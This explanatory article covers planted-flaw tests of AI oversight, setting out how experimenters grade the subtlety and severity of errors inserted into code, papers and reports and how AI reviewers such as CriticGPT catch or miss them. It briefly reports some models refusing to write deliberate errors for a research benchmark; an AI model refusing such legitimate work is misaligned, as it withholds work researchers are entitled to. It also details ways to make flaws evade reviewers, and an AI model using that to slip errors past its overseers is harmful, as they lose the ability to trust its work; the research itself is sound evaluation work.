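# Grading how subtle and how severe planted flaws are in tests of AI oversight

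## What planted flaws test, and how subtlety differs from severity

Planted-flaw testing measures how well a reviewer finds mistakes. An experimenter edits an error into a finished piece of work, such as a program or a scientific paper, and gives it to the reviewer without pointing the error out. The experimenter counts a catch if the reviewer objects to that error and a miss otherwise. AI safety researchers use the method to study oversight, which means checking what AI systems produce before anyone acts on it or uses it to train another system. The reviewer is called the overseer, and may be a person, an AI model or a combination of the two that accepts, rejects or criticises the work.

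The result depends heavily on which flaws the experimenter plants. Flaws vary in subtlety, which is how hard they are to notice, and in severity, which is how much harm they would do if they went uncaught. Experimenters have often put both properties on a single scale, which makes an overseer's score hard to interpret.

### Why experimenters plant flaws

If an overseer's job is to mark a multiple-choice exam, the experimenter can check its marks against an answer key. Most of the work that people want to hand to AI systems has no such key. For example, nobody has a complete list of what is wrong with a research report or a long program. If an overseer raises ten objections to such work, the experimenter has to judge whether each one is correct, and still has no way to count the errors that both of them missed.

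*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how this problem arose at OpenAI during the training of CriticGPT, a language model that writes criticisms of computer code. The team needed people to rate the criticisms, but raters may reward good style, struggle to verify obscure claims, and can overlook the same important bug that the criticism overlooked. Many of the programs also had no serious fault to find. So the team paid contractors to insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and to describe each bug as if they had just found it in a code review.

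Two contractors who compared the same pair of criticisms often disagreed about which was better when the code came from the ordinary stream of badly rated answers. They agreed a good deal more when the code contained an inserted bug and they had a description of it to check the criticisms against. Among the separate questions on the rating form, agreement was highest on the narrowest one, whether the criticism mentioned that particular bug.

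Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, also used planted errors to measure what AI reviewers of scientific papers catch. Having several models judge one another's reviews can't show whether they all miss the same errors, and human peer review varies too much in quality to serve as the standard. He therefore planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed are perhaps the best argument for planting errors, because a tally of what the systems found would not have included them if they had been in the original papers. All seven were deletions. In one paper, for instance, Litvak removed the disclosures about preregistration (the public filing of a study's plan in advance) and the statement that the paper reported all its measures and exclusions, and no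 system flagged the gap.

Graders know which flaws they planted in a document, but not what other faults it has. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers in the run where it caught 71 planted flaws, and Litvak did not assess whether the other comments were correct. Some probably were, since published papers have faults of their own. But an overseer could catch every planted flaw by complaining about everything. Milder forms of this do occur, as McAleese and colleagues found that models that invented bugs more often were also more likely to catch the real ones.

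Experimenters measure two rates. The detection rate is the share of planted flaws that the overseer catches under a stated scoring rule. The false alarm rate is the share of clean controls (the same kind of work with no flaw planted) that the overseer wrongly objects to. Suppose a test has 50 flawed reports and 50 clean ones. An overseer who catches 40 of the flaws and wrongly objects to 5 clean reports has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%. An overseer who rejects all 100 reports with a list of every conceivable complaint scores 100% on both rates and is useless for telling flawed reports from clean ones.

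It can be hard to tell whether a reviewer has wrongly objected to a clean control, because a control made from a real paper may contain a real mistake. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, gave each reviewer an unaltered copy of every paper and then checked which of the objections to it were actually mistaken. The alternative is to establish beforehand that the clean work is sound. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, did this with five datasets in fields from medicine to the constructed language Lojban. The datasets contain long solutions that experts have confirmed as correct, and flawed ones in which experts have identified the specific error. They wanted the errors identified because an overseer can reject a flawed answer for a bad reason, and a verdict of "reject" alone would not show this. A testbed is a set of tasks together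 with its flawed answers, clean answers and scoring rules.

### Two properties of a flaw

Subtlety is how hard a flaw is to notice for a given overseer with given time and tools. The same flaw can be subtle for one overseer and plain for another, so calling a flaw "subtle" is incomplete without naming the overseer. McAleese and colleagues' contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each piece of code, but they missed many inserted bugs, partly because some of them did not know the libraries in question. When the same team trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code, small models did poorly and larger ones did steadily better on the same bugs. Litvak's seven deletions defeated every AI reviewer he tried, yet anyone with the original papers and a file-comparison program could have listed them in seconds.

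Severity is how much harm or error follows if the flaw goes uncaught. It depends on what people use the work for, not on who is checking it. A wrong average age in a drug trial report hardly matters to a doctor who wants to know whether the drug works. It matters more to a researcher who is using that figure to work out doses for elderly patients, even though the flaw is just as hard to spot in both cases.

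Subtlety and severity don't determine each other, so all four combinations are possible. Suppose an experimenter makes four copies of a drug trial report that readers will use to decide whether to prescribe the drug, and plants one flaw in each copy.

| | Minor | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious | A misspelt drug name in a heading | A conclusion that contradicts the main table |
| Subtle | A mean age rounded wrongly | Dropouts silently excluded, so that the drug appears to work |

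Any attentive reader will see the misspelling, and it will harm nobody. A reader who compares the conclusion ("the drug helps") with the table (equal recovery in both groups) will see the contradiction just as easily, but one who skips the table may prescribe a useless drug. The wrongly rounded age is printed as 54.4, but the underlying figure is 54.46, which rounds to 54.5. Only someone who redoes the rounding will notice, and no prescription depends on it.

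Suppose 100 patients took the drug and 100 took a placebo, and 30 recovered in each group, so the drug did not improve recovery. But 40 of the patients on the drug dropped out because of side effects, and none of those 40 recovered. If the report leaves them out, the recovery rate on the drug becomes 30 out of 60, or 50%, against 30% on the placebo. Every percentage in the table is correct for the patients it covers, and the conclusion follows from the table. The only sign of the omission is that the methods paragraph mentions 200 patients and the table adds up to 160. An overseer who does not add up the columns will approve a report that recommends an ineffective drug with unpleasant side effects.

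### Why the two get confused

Subtlety and severity are different, but people confuse them because they often move together. Suppose an experimenter tampers with the dose in a treatment guideline. Changing 10 mg to 11 mg is hard to see and probably harmless, while changing it to 1,000 mg is hard to miss and could kill someone. As long as the experimenter makes the same kind of edit and varies only its size, a bigger change is both easier to notice and more damaging. Zubeldia and colleagues use words for subtlety to label the three levels of "severity" in their benchmark: subtle, clear and blatant.

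A single scale from "subtle and minor" to "obvious and severe" doesn't work when flaws differ in kind. It has no place for the misspelt heading, which is obvious but minor, or the missing dropouts, which are subtle but severe. The size of the edit is no guide either, since hiding the dropouts may take only a few changed numbers. Subtler flaws can even be the more severe ones, as with CriticGPT, where the inserted bugs were both harder to catch and more severe than bugs that human raters had already detected. If an experimenter uses only one scale and an overseer misses most of the flaws at its lower end, the experimenter can't tell whether the overseer missed rounding errors or hidden dropouts.

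Collecting separate evidence on subtlety and severity is not especially hard. *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests whether AI models can detect flaws in the design of machine-learning experiments, partly does this in its validation procedure. Human reviewers see the original and flawed designs side by side and choose the sounder one or answer "Unclear". They learn what the flaw is only after choosing, and then judge whether it is fair and consequential. The choice gives some indication of how visible the flaw is, although a side-by-side comparison is much easier than ordinary reviewing, where there is no original to compare. The later judgement gives evidence of how much the flaw matters, but combines this with whether the flaw is fair.

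### Separate ratings in lung scans

Radiologists have separated subtlety from severity for much longer. A lung nodule is a small spot on a chest scan that may be harmless or may be an early cancer. Nodules aren't planted, but a radiologist reading a scan has much the same job as an overseer, which is to find a small abnormality in a large amount of normal material. *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)* (Armato, McLennan and colleagues, 2011) describes a public collection of 1,018 chest CT scans, usually known as LIDC-IDRI, which seven academic centres and eight companies built for developing and testing detection software. Four experienced radiologists read each scan. They first marked lesions without seeing one another's marks, then saw the other three's marks, without names, and could revise their own. Each radiologist then independently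 rated every nodule that he or she judged to be at least 3 mm across on characteristics including subtlety and likelihood of malignancy. The malignancy ratings run from 1, "Highly Unlikely for Cancer", to 5, "Highly Suspicious for Cancer", as worded in *Highly accurate model for prediction of lung nodule malignancy with CT scans*.

So a faint nodule that looks malignant and a conspicuous one that looks benign get different pairs of ratings. Testing a detection program on these scans can show whether it misses the faint nodules, the dangerous-looking ones, or mainly those that are both. Researchers can also use the collection to measure whether subtlety and danger go together in lungs, and *Semantic characteristic grading of pulmonary nodules based on deep neural networks* reports how the rated characteristics correlate with malignancy. Armato and colleagues mention a similar Japanese set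 that predates LIDC-IDRI and lists each nodule's subtlety rating and malignancy status separately. Its 247 chest radiographs include 93 with no nodule, which can serve as clean controls.

The ratings have weaknesses that anyone who grades planted flaws is likely to run into too. The malignancy score is an opinion, and Fedorov, Hancock and colleagues (2020), who converted the annotations to a standard file format in *DICOM re‐encoding of volumetrically annotated Lung Imaging Database Consortium (LIDC) nodules*, list the lack of pathology-confirmed malignancy for individual nodules among the limitations of the data. They also point out that the meaning of each score is in a separate document, so a user could accidentally read a scale backwards. This is an easy mistake with a scale named "subtlety", since a high number could mean either "very subtle" or "very easy to see".

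A deeper problem is that the subtlety score comes from radiologists who already know the nodule is there and are estimating how hard it would be to spot for someone who didn't. One could test the score by checking whether the nodules rated most subtle were the ones radiologists missed on their first, independent reading, but the public files contain only the marks from after the second round. Experts also don't always see the same things. Even after seeing each other's marks, all four radiologists agreed on only 928 of the 2,669 lesions that at least one of them marked as a nodule of 3 mm or more.

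### From a score to work not yet seen

An overseer who catches three of the four flaws in the drug-trial report has a detection rate of 75%, whichever flaw they miss. The report is still safe to use if they miss the rounded age, but if they miss the dropouts, doctors prescribe an ineffective drug that makes patients ill.

An overseer's detection rate depends on the mix of obvious and subtle flaws the experimenter plants, as well as on the overseer's skill. For example, an overseer might catch 95% of obvious flaws and 20% of subtle ones. On a test with 80 obvious flaws and 20 subtle ones, this overseer would catch 76 obvious flaws and 4 subtle ones, for a detection rate of 80%. On a test with 20 obvious flaws and 80 subtle ones, the same overseer would catch 19 and 16, for a rate of 35%.

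In real use nobody chooses the flaws, and usually nobody knows their proportions. Litvak spread his 100 errors evenly across categories he had drawn up, and he says the most important limitation of his test is that nobody knows how those errors compare with the ones in real papers. The kinds that AI reviewers miss might be the most common and the most important. An overseer that caught 80% of the flaws in an experiment might therefore catch a different share in work it has not yet seen.

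## Setting how much a flaw matters

Before anyone takes the test, the experimenter has to decide which planted flaws are serious. In a consequence test, the experimenter compares outcomes with and without the flaw, and counts it as severe if it changes the final answer, the conclusion or somebody's action. Alternatively, experts can rate each flaw on an ordered scale such as trivial, minor and major. Some experimenters also give each flaw a numerical weight for how bad it is to miss compared with the others.

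### Consequence tests

A consequence test needs a decision and a rule for making it. Suppose a doctor prescribes the drug from the earlier trial report only if it beats the placebo by at least 10 percentage points. The honest report shows no advantage, so she doesn't prescribe it. The report that leaves out the dropouts shows an advantage of 20 points, so she does. The wrongly rounded age has no effect because her rule doesn't use it. Nobody has to judge how bad the flaws are, and anyone who applies the same rule to the same reports gets the same result.

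But a doctor who wants a 25-point advantage won't prescribe the drug in either case, so leaving out the dropouts does her patients no harm. The experimenter usually can't observe who will read the report or how they will decide. The best available substitute is to specify a reader and the rule that reader uses to decide, and perhaps to repeat the test with a second reader who uses the work for a different purpose.

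The test can also miss flaws that do harm only in combination. If one flaw adds 6 points to the drug's apparent advantage and another adds 7, neither alone pushes the advantage past the 10-point threshold, so both look harmless when the experimenter tests them one at a time. But a report with both flaws shows a 13-point advantage, so the doctor prescribes the drug.

### Errors that leave the answer right

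With a mathematics problem, the obvious consequence to check is whether the flaw changes the final answer. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) separates errors that change the answer from errors that don't. The paper audits CoT-Pass@k, a metric meant to distinguish sound reasoning from lucky guesses by giving a model credit for a solution only if the final answer is right and an AI judge approves the reasoning.

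They took 720 correct solutions to competition and exam problems and used fixed text edits to make four damaged copies of each. Three AI judges then assessed every version three times, and the majority verdict counted. The table shows the share of solutions each judge accepted.

| Version of the solution | Final answer | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Right | 93% | 98% | 90% |
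| One number changed mid-solution | Right | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | Right | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | Wrong | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer changed wherever it appears | Wrong | 25% | 54% | 62% |

The same edit can have zero severity for one user and high severity for another. A wrong number in the middle of a solution doesn't affect a student who only wants the answer, but it matters to someone using CoT-Pass@k, whose judge is meant to catch broken steps.

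The judges accepted solutions with a changed number as readily as clean ones, but this may not show that they missed serious flaws, because Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether each changed number carried into later steps. Some may have been in side remarks that the argument did not depend on, and a judge that accepted those solutions would have missed little. The last two rows are better evidence that V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 were not checking the steps. Both judges accepted solutions with the answer changed throughout more often than solutions with it changed only at the end, even though changing it throughout damages more of the reasoning.

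The audit also includes a case where severity stays fixed while subtlety varies. In an exam, an answer that is off by 1% is as wrong as one that is off by half. When the wrong answer ran consistently through the solution, Qwen3.6 accepted 71% of wrong answers within 1% of the correct value and 26% of those more than double the correct value.

### Errors written to break a claim

A research paper has no single final answer, so some experimenters aim their errors at its main claims. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, started with 623 machine-learning papers accepted at a major conference. They had two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5, list the falsifiable claims in each paper and then rewrite passages so that one claim no longer held. They told the models to insert a core conceptual flaw that fitted the surrounding text and could be detected by a reader from the paper alone.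 After filtering, the benchmark contained 713 altered papers, each with one error.

Every error was therefore written to invalidate a key claim, but no step checked whether it did. An AI filter checked only that the new passage did not point out the error or repeat a limitation already stated in the paper, and it passed 99% of the errors. Human annotators then judged whether a sample of the edits were valid scientific errors, and accepted 53 of 59 from Gemini and 57 of 59 from GPT 5. A valid error can still leave the claim standing, for example when a second experiment supports it. The annotators could have checked severity by answering one more question, whether the claim still stands in the altered paper.

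Xi and colleagues then asked five models to find the errors, allowing each model up to ten suspect passages per paper, ranked by importance. GPT 5 did best, finding 39.1% of the errors with all ten passages but only 9% with its top-ranked passage alone. The weakest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 19.8% with ten. The errors were meant to invalidate a paper's main claims, but Xi and colleagues had already discarded those that the inserting model judged too easy or found itself, which removed 93% of the errors GPT 5 wrote and 61% of Gemini's. The low detection rates are therefore for errors selected to be hard as well as severe, and they don't show how often these models miss severe errors in general.

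Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, set severity by where the error sits in the paper's argument. In their account of a sound paper, the method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support a finding that the paper offers as its contribution. They used a language model to break one link in this chain, under the paper's most important finding where possible:

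- A finding edit overstates what the conclusions support, for instance by turning a correlation into a cause or dropping a condition.
- A conclusion edit adds a claimed result that the experiments never produced.
- A result edit weakens or reverses a result, so that the conclusion drawn from it no longer follows.

Breaking a step in a paper's argument should leave every claim that depends on it unsupported, whoever reads the paper. In practice, the damage also depends on how much the edit changes. One edit to a result lowered a score for ChatGPT's consistency from 0.907 to 0.807, which undermines a conclusion that needs a score of 0.9 but not one that needs 0.7.

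The full set has 391 such versions of 133 papers. Dycke and Gurevych compared automatic reviews of the flawed papers, the original papers, and papers with harmless edits such as a switch from American to British spelling. For every reviewing system they tested, breaking the paper's logic had no significantly greater effect on the review than the harmless edits did. This held for the overall score, the share of positive comments and the attention the review gave to soundness.

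Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, later used 115 papers from this set, each with one error, to test a reviewing agent that keeps a log of claims and evidence as it reads. They counted an error as found if the review listed it among the paper's weaknesses. ProReviewer found 27% of the errors, the most of any system they tested. AI-Scientist-v2 came second with 21%, using a far larger model. ProReviewer had logged some of the other errors but left them out of its reviews.

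AI-Scientist-v2 found 26% of the errors in results and 27% of the errors in conclusions, but only 9% of the errors in findings. ProReviewer's rates for the three kinds ranged from 24% to 29%. If the three kinds do equal damage, errors in findings are harder for AI-Scientist-v2 to detect. They might also be less serious on average, since changing one word can be enough to overstate a finding. Separate severity ratings for each edit would help distinguish these explanations.

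### Expert ratings

Experts can rate a flaw even when there is no single decision to test it against. They need a written definition of each severity level, a statement of what the work will be used for, and a description of the flaw. At least two people should rate each flaw independently, so that the experimenter can report how often they agree.

*Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial* examines published corrections to clinical trial reports and grades each error by its consequences. A major error affects the analysis or interpretation of a primary outcome and, through it, the study's conclusions. A minor error affects the analysis or interpretation of an outcome but not the conclusions. Of 38 corrected errors, 6 were major, 20 minor and 12 trivial.

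Even with these definitions, the rating depends on who will use the report. The study's examples of minor errors include standard errors labelled as standard deviations for a secondary outcome. This mistake doesn't change the trial's conclusions, so a doctor can ignore it. But the standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of patients, so with 100 patients in a group, the mislabelled figure is a tenth of the true standard deviation. A researcher who pools the results of several trials would treat this one as far more precise than it is, and might well call the error major.

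Two raters can agree often without making the same distinctions. Suppose each rater independently labels 90% of the flaws major, choosing at random. They will both say "major" 81% of the time and both say "minor" 1% of the time, so they agree on 82% of the flaws. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement expected by chance given how often each rater uses each label, is 0. Another statistic, S, which assumes that chance agreement between two labels is always 50%, is 0.64 for the same ratings. Publishing the full table of ratings is safer than publishing either number alone.

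### Major errors and journal reviewers

Medical journals were planting errors and labeling their severity long before language models could review papers. In 1998, according to the medical blog KevinMD (2013), *Annals of Emergency Medicine* sent 203 reviewers a fictitious manuscript full of major and minor errors. The same year, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper, and according to *The Peer Review Process* no reviewer spotted more than five.

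The largest of these studies is a trial with 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) used its data to study which errors the reviewers found. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, the experimenters put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers, and between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%) in the first paper, rising to 3.0 (33%) in the third. Labeling an error "major" evidently did not predict whether a reviewer would notice it.

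The 29% figure doesn't measure how often reviewers let a fatally flawed paper through. The major error they found most often was biased randomisation, meaning that the way patients were assigned to treatments could make the groups differ from the start. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had identified it, compared with under 40% of those who didn't reject. A reviewer who has found one fatal error has little reason to look for the other eight, because they won't change the recommendation and so no longer matter by a consequence test on it. Planting only one severe flaw per document, as Xi and colleagues did, gives a clean detection rate for each flaw.

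The *BMJ* trial also tested whether training helps. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) compared reviewers who attended a workshop or received a self-taught package with an untrained control group. Both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the controls, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later, according to a summary on a site run by ASAPbio, a non-profit that works on scientific publishing. Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection, although they spent no longer on their reviews. A later review of ten studies by Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

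### Cost weights

Ratings put flaws in order but don't say how many minor ones are as bad as one major one. Translation assessors deal with this by attaching numbers to the levels. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for scoring translations, an annotator marks each error and gives it a severity. The score adds up a penalty for every error, usually adjusted for the length of the text. A common set of penalties is 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, so that

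total penalty = (minor errors × 1) + (major errors × 5) + (critical errors × 25).

The choice of penalties can determine which translation scores best. Suppose that, of three translations of the same text, A has twelve minor errors, B has two major errors and C has one critical error.

| Penalties (minor, major, critical) | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 25 | 12 | 10 | 25 | B |
| 1, 10, 25 | 12 | 20 | 25 | A |
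| 1, 5, 8 | 12 | 10 | 8 | C |

Any of the three can come out best, although the errors haven't changed. Large penalties also magnify disagreements between annotators. With the usual penalties, if one annotator calls an error major and another calls it critical, their totals differ by 20 points, which is more than the total penalty for A's twelve errors.

Weights are easier to defend when they represent something countable, such as patients harmed or hours spent repairing a program. Even then, adding them up is valid only if each flaw does its harm independently, which isn't true of the *BMJ* papers with nine major errors. Experimenters who use weights should publish the number of flaws at each severity level, so that readers with other priorities can recalculate the total.

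### The smallest flaw worth planting

The mildest flaws on any severity scale are changes so small that experts dispute whether they are errors. If an overseer doesn't object to one of these, the experimenter records a miss, but the overseer may have been right.

Dycke and Gurevych's validation study had this problem. Three researchers looked at altered papers with the edits highlighted and judged whether each edit damaged the paper's soundness. They said yes for 90.2% of 92 altered papers, but agreement was measured on only 25 of the 92, and S was just 0.20. On a yes-or-no question, that means they agreed 60% of the time, when tossing coins would give 50%. In their comments, the researchers pointed to edits such as inserting the word "significant", which some readers take as a statistical claim and others as ordinary emphasis.

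Annotators agreed much more often in FLAWS, where pairs of them judged 58 inserted errors and never disagreed about whether one was valid. The model had been told to write core conceptual flaws, which may be easier to recognise once someone points them out. The annotators also had an easier task, since they only had to say whether there was an error, not whether it made the paper unsound.

Invalid flaws lower the measured detection rate. Annotators rejected 6 of the 59 Gemini-inserted errors they examined, or about 10%. If that share holds for the whole Gemini set, an overseer who found every real error and nothing else would score about 90%. GPT 5 found 44% of the errors in that set. If none of those were invalid, it found about 49% of the real errors (44 ÷ 0.9). The bias is likely to be worst among the subtlest flaws, because an edit that is hard to notice often changes very little.

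Someone who knows exactly where each planted flaw is should therefore confirm it. This checker should compare the original and altered passages and say whether the change is an error, and what difference it makes to the stated use. The experimenter should drop a flaw if two such checkers can't agree that it is an error. The wrongly rounded age in the drug-trial report might be dropped for this reason, since one checker could call it a mistake while another assumes that the authors cut off the second decimal.

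### The drug-trial flaws graded three ways

Suppose the doctors of 1,000 patients read the drug-trial report, and half of those doctors read only its conclusion. As in the trial, 40% of patients who take the drug get side effects bad enough to make them stop. The flaw's weight here is the number of patients who get such side effects from a drug that doesn't help them.

| Flaw | Does prescribing change? | Expert rating | Cost weight |
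|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelt drug name in a heading | No | Trivial | 0 |
| Conclusion contradicts the main table | Only for doctors who skip the table | Major | 200 |
| Mean age rounded wrongly | No | Trivial, or not an error | 0 |
| Dropouts silently excluded | Yes | Major | 400 |

The methods give matching results for the misspelling and the missing dropouts but differ on the contradictory conclusion. An expert rates it major, like the missing dropouts, because it misreports the primary outcome. The consequence test gives a different answer for each kind of doctor. The cost weight makes it half as bad as the missing dropouts, but only because of the guess that half the doctors skip the table. If nine in ten skipped it, the weight would be 360.

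The contradiction does less harm only because it is obvious enough that many doctors notice it and protect their patients. The weight was supposed to measure severity alone, but it now also depends on subtlety. To separate severity from subtlety, the experimenter can calculate the harm as if every reader believed the flawed statement. Both flaws then put all 1,000 patients on a useless drug, and both have a weight of 400.

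## Writing flaws at a chosen level of subtlety

Once severity is set, the experimenter has to make each flaw as hard to notice as the test requires, by changing the flaw itself or the work around it. Many of these changes don't affect the harm, so the experimenter can vary subtlety alone.

### What makes a flaw harder to notice

The simplest way to control subtlety is to vary the size of a numerical change. This works well for exam answers, where every wrong answer is equally severe, but not for drug doses, where changing the size also changes the severity. Size also means different things for different kinds of flaw. Zubeldia and colleagues designed their three levels, from subtle to blatant, to be comparable only within each type of error, so a "subtle" citation error may be easier to find than a "subtle" error in an equation.

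A wrong number is also easier to catch when the sentence that contradicts it is nearby, because the overseer doesn't have to remember that sentence or look for it. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight subject areas and compared ways of using a model to find them. The simplest was a single prompt to review the whole paper. Another was OpenAIReview, an open-source program that has the model read one passage at a time, along with the neighbouring passages and a running summary of the definitions, equations and claims so far. Detection of faulty reasoning rose from 36.8% with the single prompt to 68.4% with OpenAIReview, while detection of small edits to the mathematics rose less. Nguyen and colleagues link this difference to distance, since errors in prose often depend on text further away. But faulty reasoning also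 differs from an altered symbol in other ways. An experiment could better isolate the effect of distance by planting one wrong number and moving only the sentence that contradicts it.

Sometimes nothing in the text contradicts the flaw. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes find-and-replace edits to manuscripts, such as changing a value in the abstract so that it conflicts with a table. In some manuscripts, the only evidence against the error was in a figure, so an overseer that received only the text could not have found it. Overseers can also miss errors that the text does contradict. Many of the errors that Fang and colleagues' reviewing agent missed were numerical inconsistencies.

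When the evidence of a flaw isn't in the document, the overseer has to supply it, so an author can also control subtlety by choosing what expertise the flaw requires. Suppose a trial report misstates the highest safe dose of a drug. A pharmacist may see the mistake at once, while a statistician could check every calculation in the report and never suspect it. If the subtlety grade is defined for a specific kind of reader, an author can deliberately write a flaw that is hard for statisticians to find but easy for pharmacists.

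Deleting text is often subtler than writing something false. Litvak found that his first set of planted errors was too basic, and the models he tried caught nearly all of them, so he began deleting text to make the errors harder to catch. He removed a statistical transformation that the meta-analysis needed from one paper, and the sentence explaining how the authors calculated their main measure from another. A deletion leaves no false statement to check, so the overseer has to notice that something a careful paper would include is missing. For the same reason, a deletion is a fair flaw only if readers of that kind of work would expect the missing text.

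The last control is the length of the surrounding work. An experimenter can put the same flawed table in a two-page summary or a forty-page report, and the longer document leaves the overseer less time for each line. CriticGPT's tests mostly used short pieces of code, which McAleese and colleagues list as a limitation. The number of flaws per page also matters, because an overseer who has found four errors in two pages has good reason to look for a fifth. Zubeldia and colleagues spread their twelve errors per paper over three copies to keep the density closer to that of a real paper.

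### Two ladders for the missing dropouts

The drug-trial report shows how these controls work together. In the table below, every version of the report gives the same recovery rates, 50% on the drug and 30% on the placebo, and the same conclusion, that the drug works. The true rate is 30% in both groups. A doctor who believes any of the five versions would prescribe the same useless drug, so severity stays fixed while the flaw gets harder to see.

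| Step | What the report contains | What the overseer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A note under the table says that it leaves out 40 patients who stopped taking the drug | Read the note and see why it matters |
| 2 | The table says that 100 patients received the drug but gives results for 60 | Compare two numbers in one table |
| 3 | The table covers groups of 60 and 100, and the methods paragraph, several pages earlier, mentions 200 patients | Add two numbers and remember a third |
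| 4 | The table gives only percentages, the methods paragraph mentions 100 patients per group, and an appendix lists 30 recoveries on the drug | Divide 30 by 100 and get 30% instead of 50% |
| 5 | The report gives only percentages and never says how many patients joined or dropped out | Ask for the missing numbers |

Step 3 is the version from earlier sections. At step 5 an overseer can object that the report doesn't account for its patients, but can't show that the result is wrong. An experimenter who wants every flaw to be provable from the report's text should stop at step 4.

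The order is a prediction about a human reader with ordinary time and some knowledge of trials. A program that recalculates every percentage might find the flaw at step 4 as easily as at step 2, and flag nothing at step 5. A reader with no training in statistics might see nothing wrong with the note at step 1.

The reverse ladder needs flaws that differ in severity but are equally hard to see. One way to get them is to keep the step 3 report word for word and change only what happened to the 40 missing patients. The doctor still prescribes the drug only if its advantage is at least 10 percentage points, and the report always shows an advantage of 20.

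| Missing patients who recovered | True recovery rate on the drug | True advantage | Does leaving them out change her decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 40 | 50% | 20 points | No |
| 15 of 40 | 45% | 15 points | No |
| 10 of 40 | 40% | 10 points | No |
| 5 of 40 | 35% | 5 points | Yes |
| 0 of 40 | 30% | 0 points | Yes |

Subtlety is exactly constant here because the overseer reads the same page every time. But this also means the overseer can't tell the harmless omission from the serious one without access to the trial's raw data. To test whether overseers look harder for serious flaws, an experimenter needs differences in severity that overseers can see. For example, the report could leave the same 40 patients out of the table on waiting times, the one on headaches or the one on recovery. The mismatch between 160 and 200 patients is the same in each table, but subtlety is then only roughly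 constant because most readers check the recovery table more carefully.

### How CriticGPT's contractors wrote bugs

In 2024, the CriticGPT team controlled subtlety by having contractors test the bugs they inserted into code written by ChatGPT against an AI critic. The critic had to miss each bug in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce this rule, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably harder to find, both for critics and for the researchers themselves. They replaced the critic twice during data collection, so contractors tested much of the training data against ChatGPT and much of it against an early CriticGPT.

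A contractor can follow the rule and still submit a fairly easy bug. If a critic catches a bug with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it misses the bug at least once in three attempts with probability 1 − *p*³. A stricter rule would require the critic to miss all three times, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)³.

| Critic's chance of catching the bug in one attempt | Passes "at least one miss in three" | Passes "three misses in three" |
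|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 88% | 13% |
| 20% | 99% | 51% |

The same contractors then rated criticisms of the altered code, including one made from their own description of the bug. McAleese and colleagues trained a reward model to predict these ratings, and used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write criticisms that the reward model scored highly. Most of the training data came from code with inserted bugs.

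They tested the critics on two sets of bugs. One contained inserted bugs held back from training. The other contained "detected bugs", which ChatGPT had made by itself and a human rater had already noticed. The inserted bugs were harder and more severe, but this doesn't show that inserted bugs are generally harder to find than natural ones, because the detected set leaves out every natural bug that the raters overlooked.

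The choice of bugs affected what the critic learned. The version of CriticGPT trained by reinforcement learning alone did better relative to ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on detected ones. It was rewarded for finding bugs that contractors had inserted, and according to McAleese and colleagues, it learned to omit many types of error that were rare among them.

Even so, much of what the critic learned carried over to natural errors. Compared with a version of ChatGPT whose amount of training was closer to its own, it found more of the detected bugs and made fewer false claims. In automated evaluations, critics trained without any inserted bugs did far worse on both inserted and detected bugs.

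The team also looked at the 10% of cases where its largest classifier for spotting altered code was most confidently wrong, and found that critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. So a bug that one kind of detector misses completely may be only moderately hard for another. The classifier's confidence would have been a poor measure of how subtle the bugs were for the critics.

McAleese and colleagues listed the difference between inserted bugs and natural errors as one of the main limitations of their work. They suggested training models to write the bugs instead, hoping these would be closer to the mistakes models make on their own.

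### Having models write the flaws

Prompting a model is easier than training one, but its first attempts tend to be poor. When Xi and colleagues built FLAWS, their models sometimes produced superficial or stylistic mistakes until the team made the prompt stricter. Some models occasionally refused to write false science.

Each model then screened its own errors in two stages. First, a fresh copy of the model judged whether each error was too easy to find. GPT 5 discarded 81% of its errors, and Gemini 2.5 Pro discarded 16%. Next, a fresh copy searched the altered paper, knowing that it contained an error but not where. GPT 5 found 53% of the errors that had passed the first stage, and Gemini found 47%. A model's judgment of how easy an error was to find was evidently a poor predictor of whether the same model would find it.

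Well-written planted flaws can be hard to tell from natural ones. *CORRECT* (2025) reports a test in which experts saw records of AI agents failing at tasks, half of them with errors that a model had injected. The experts mistook 47.1% of the injected cases for real ones and recognised only 42.3% of the real cases as real. In *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), which tests whether readers notice gaps in research plans, raters judged 91.0% of the planted gaps plausible, compared with 93.0% of the natural ones.

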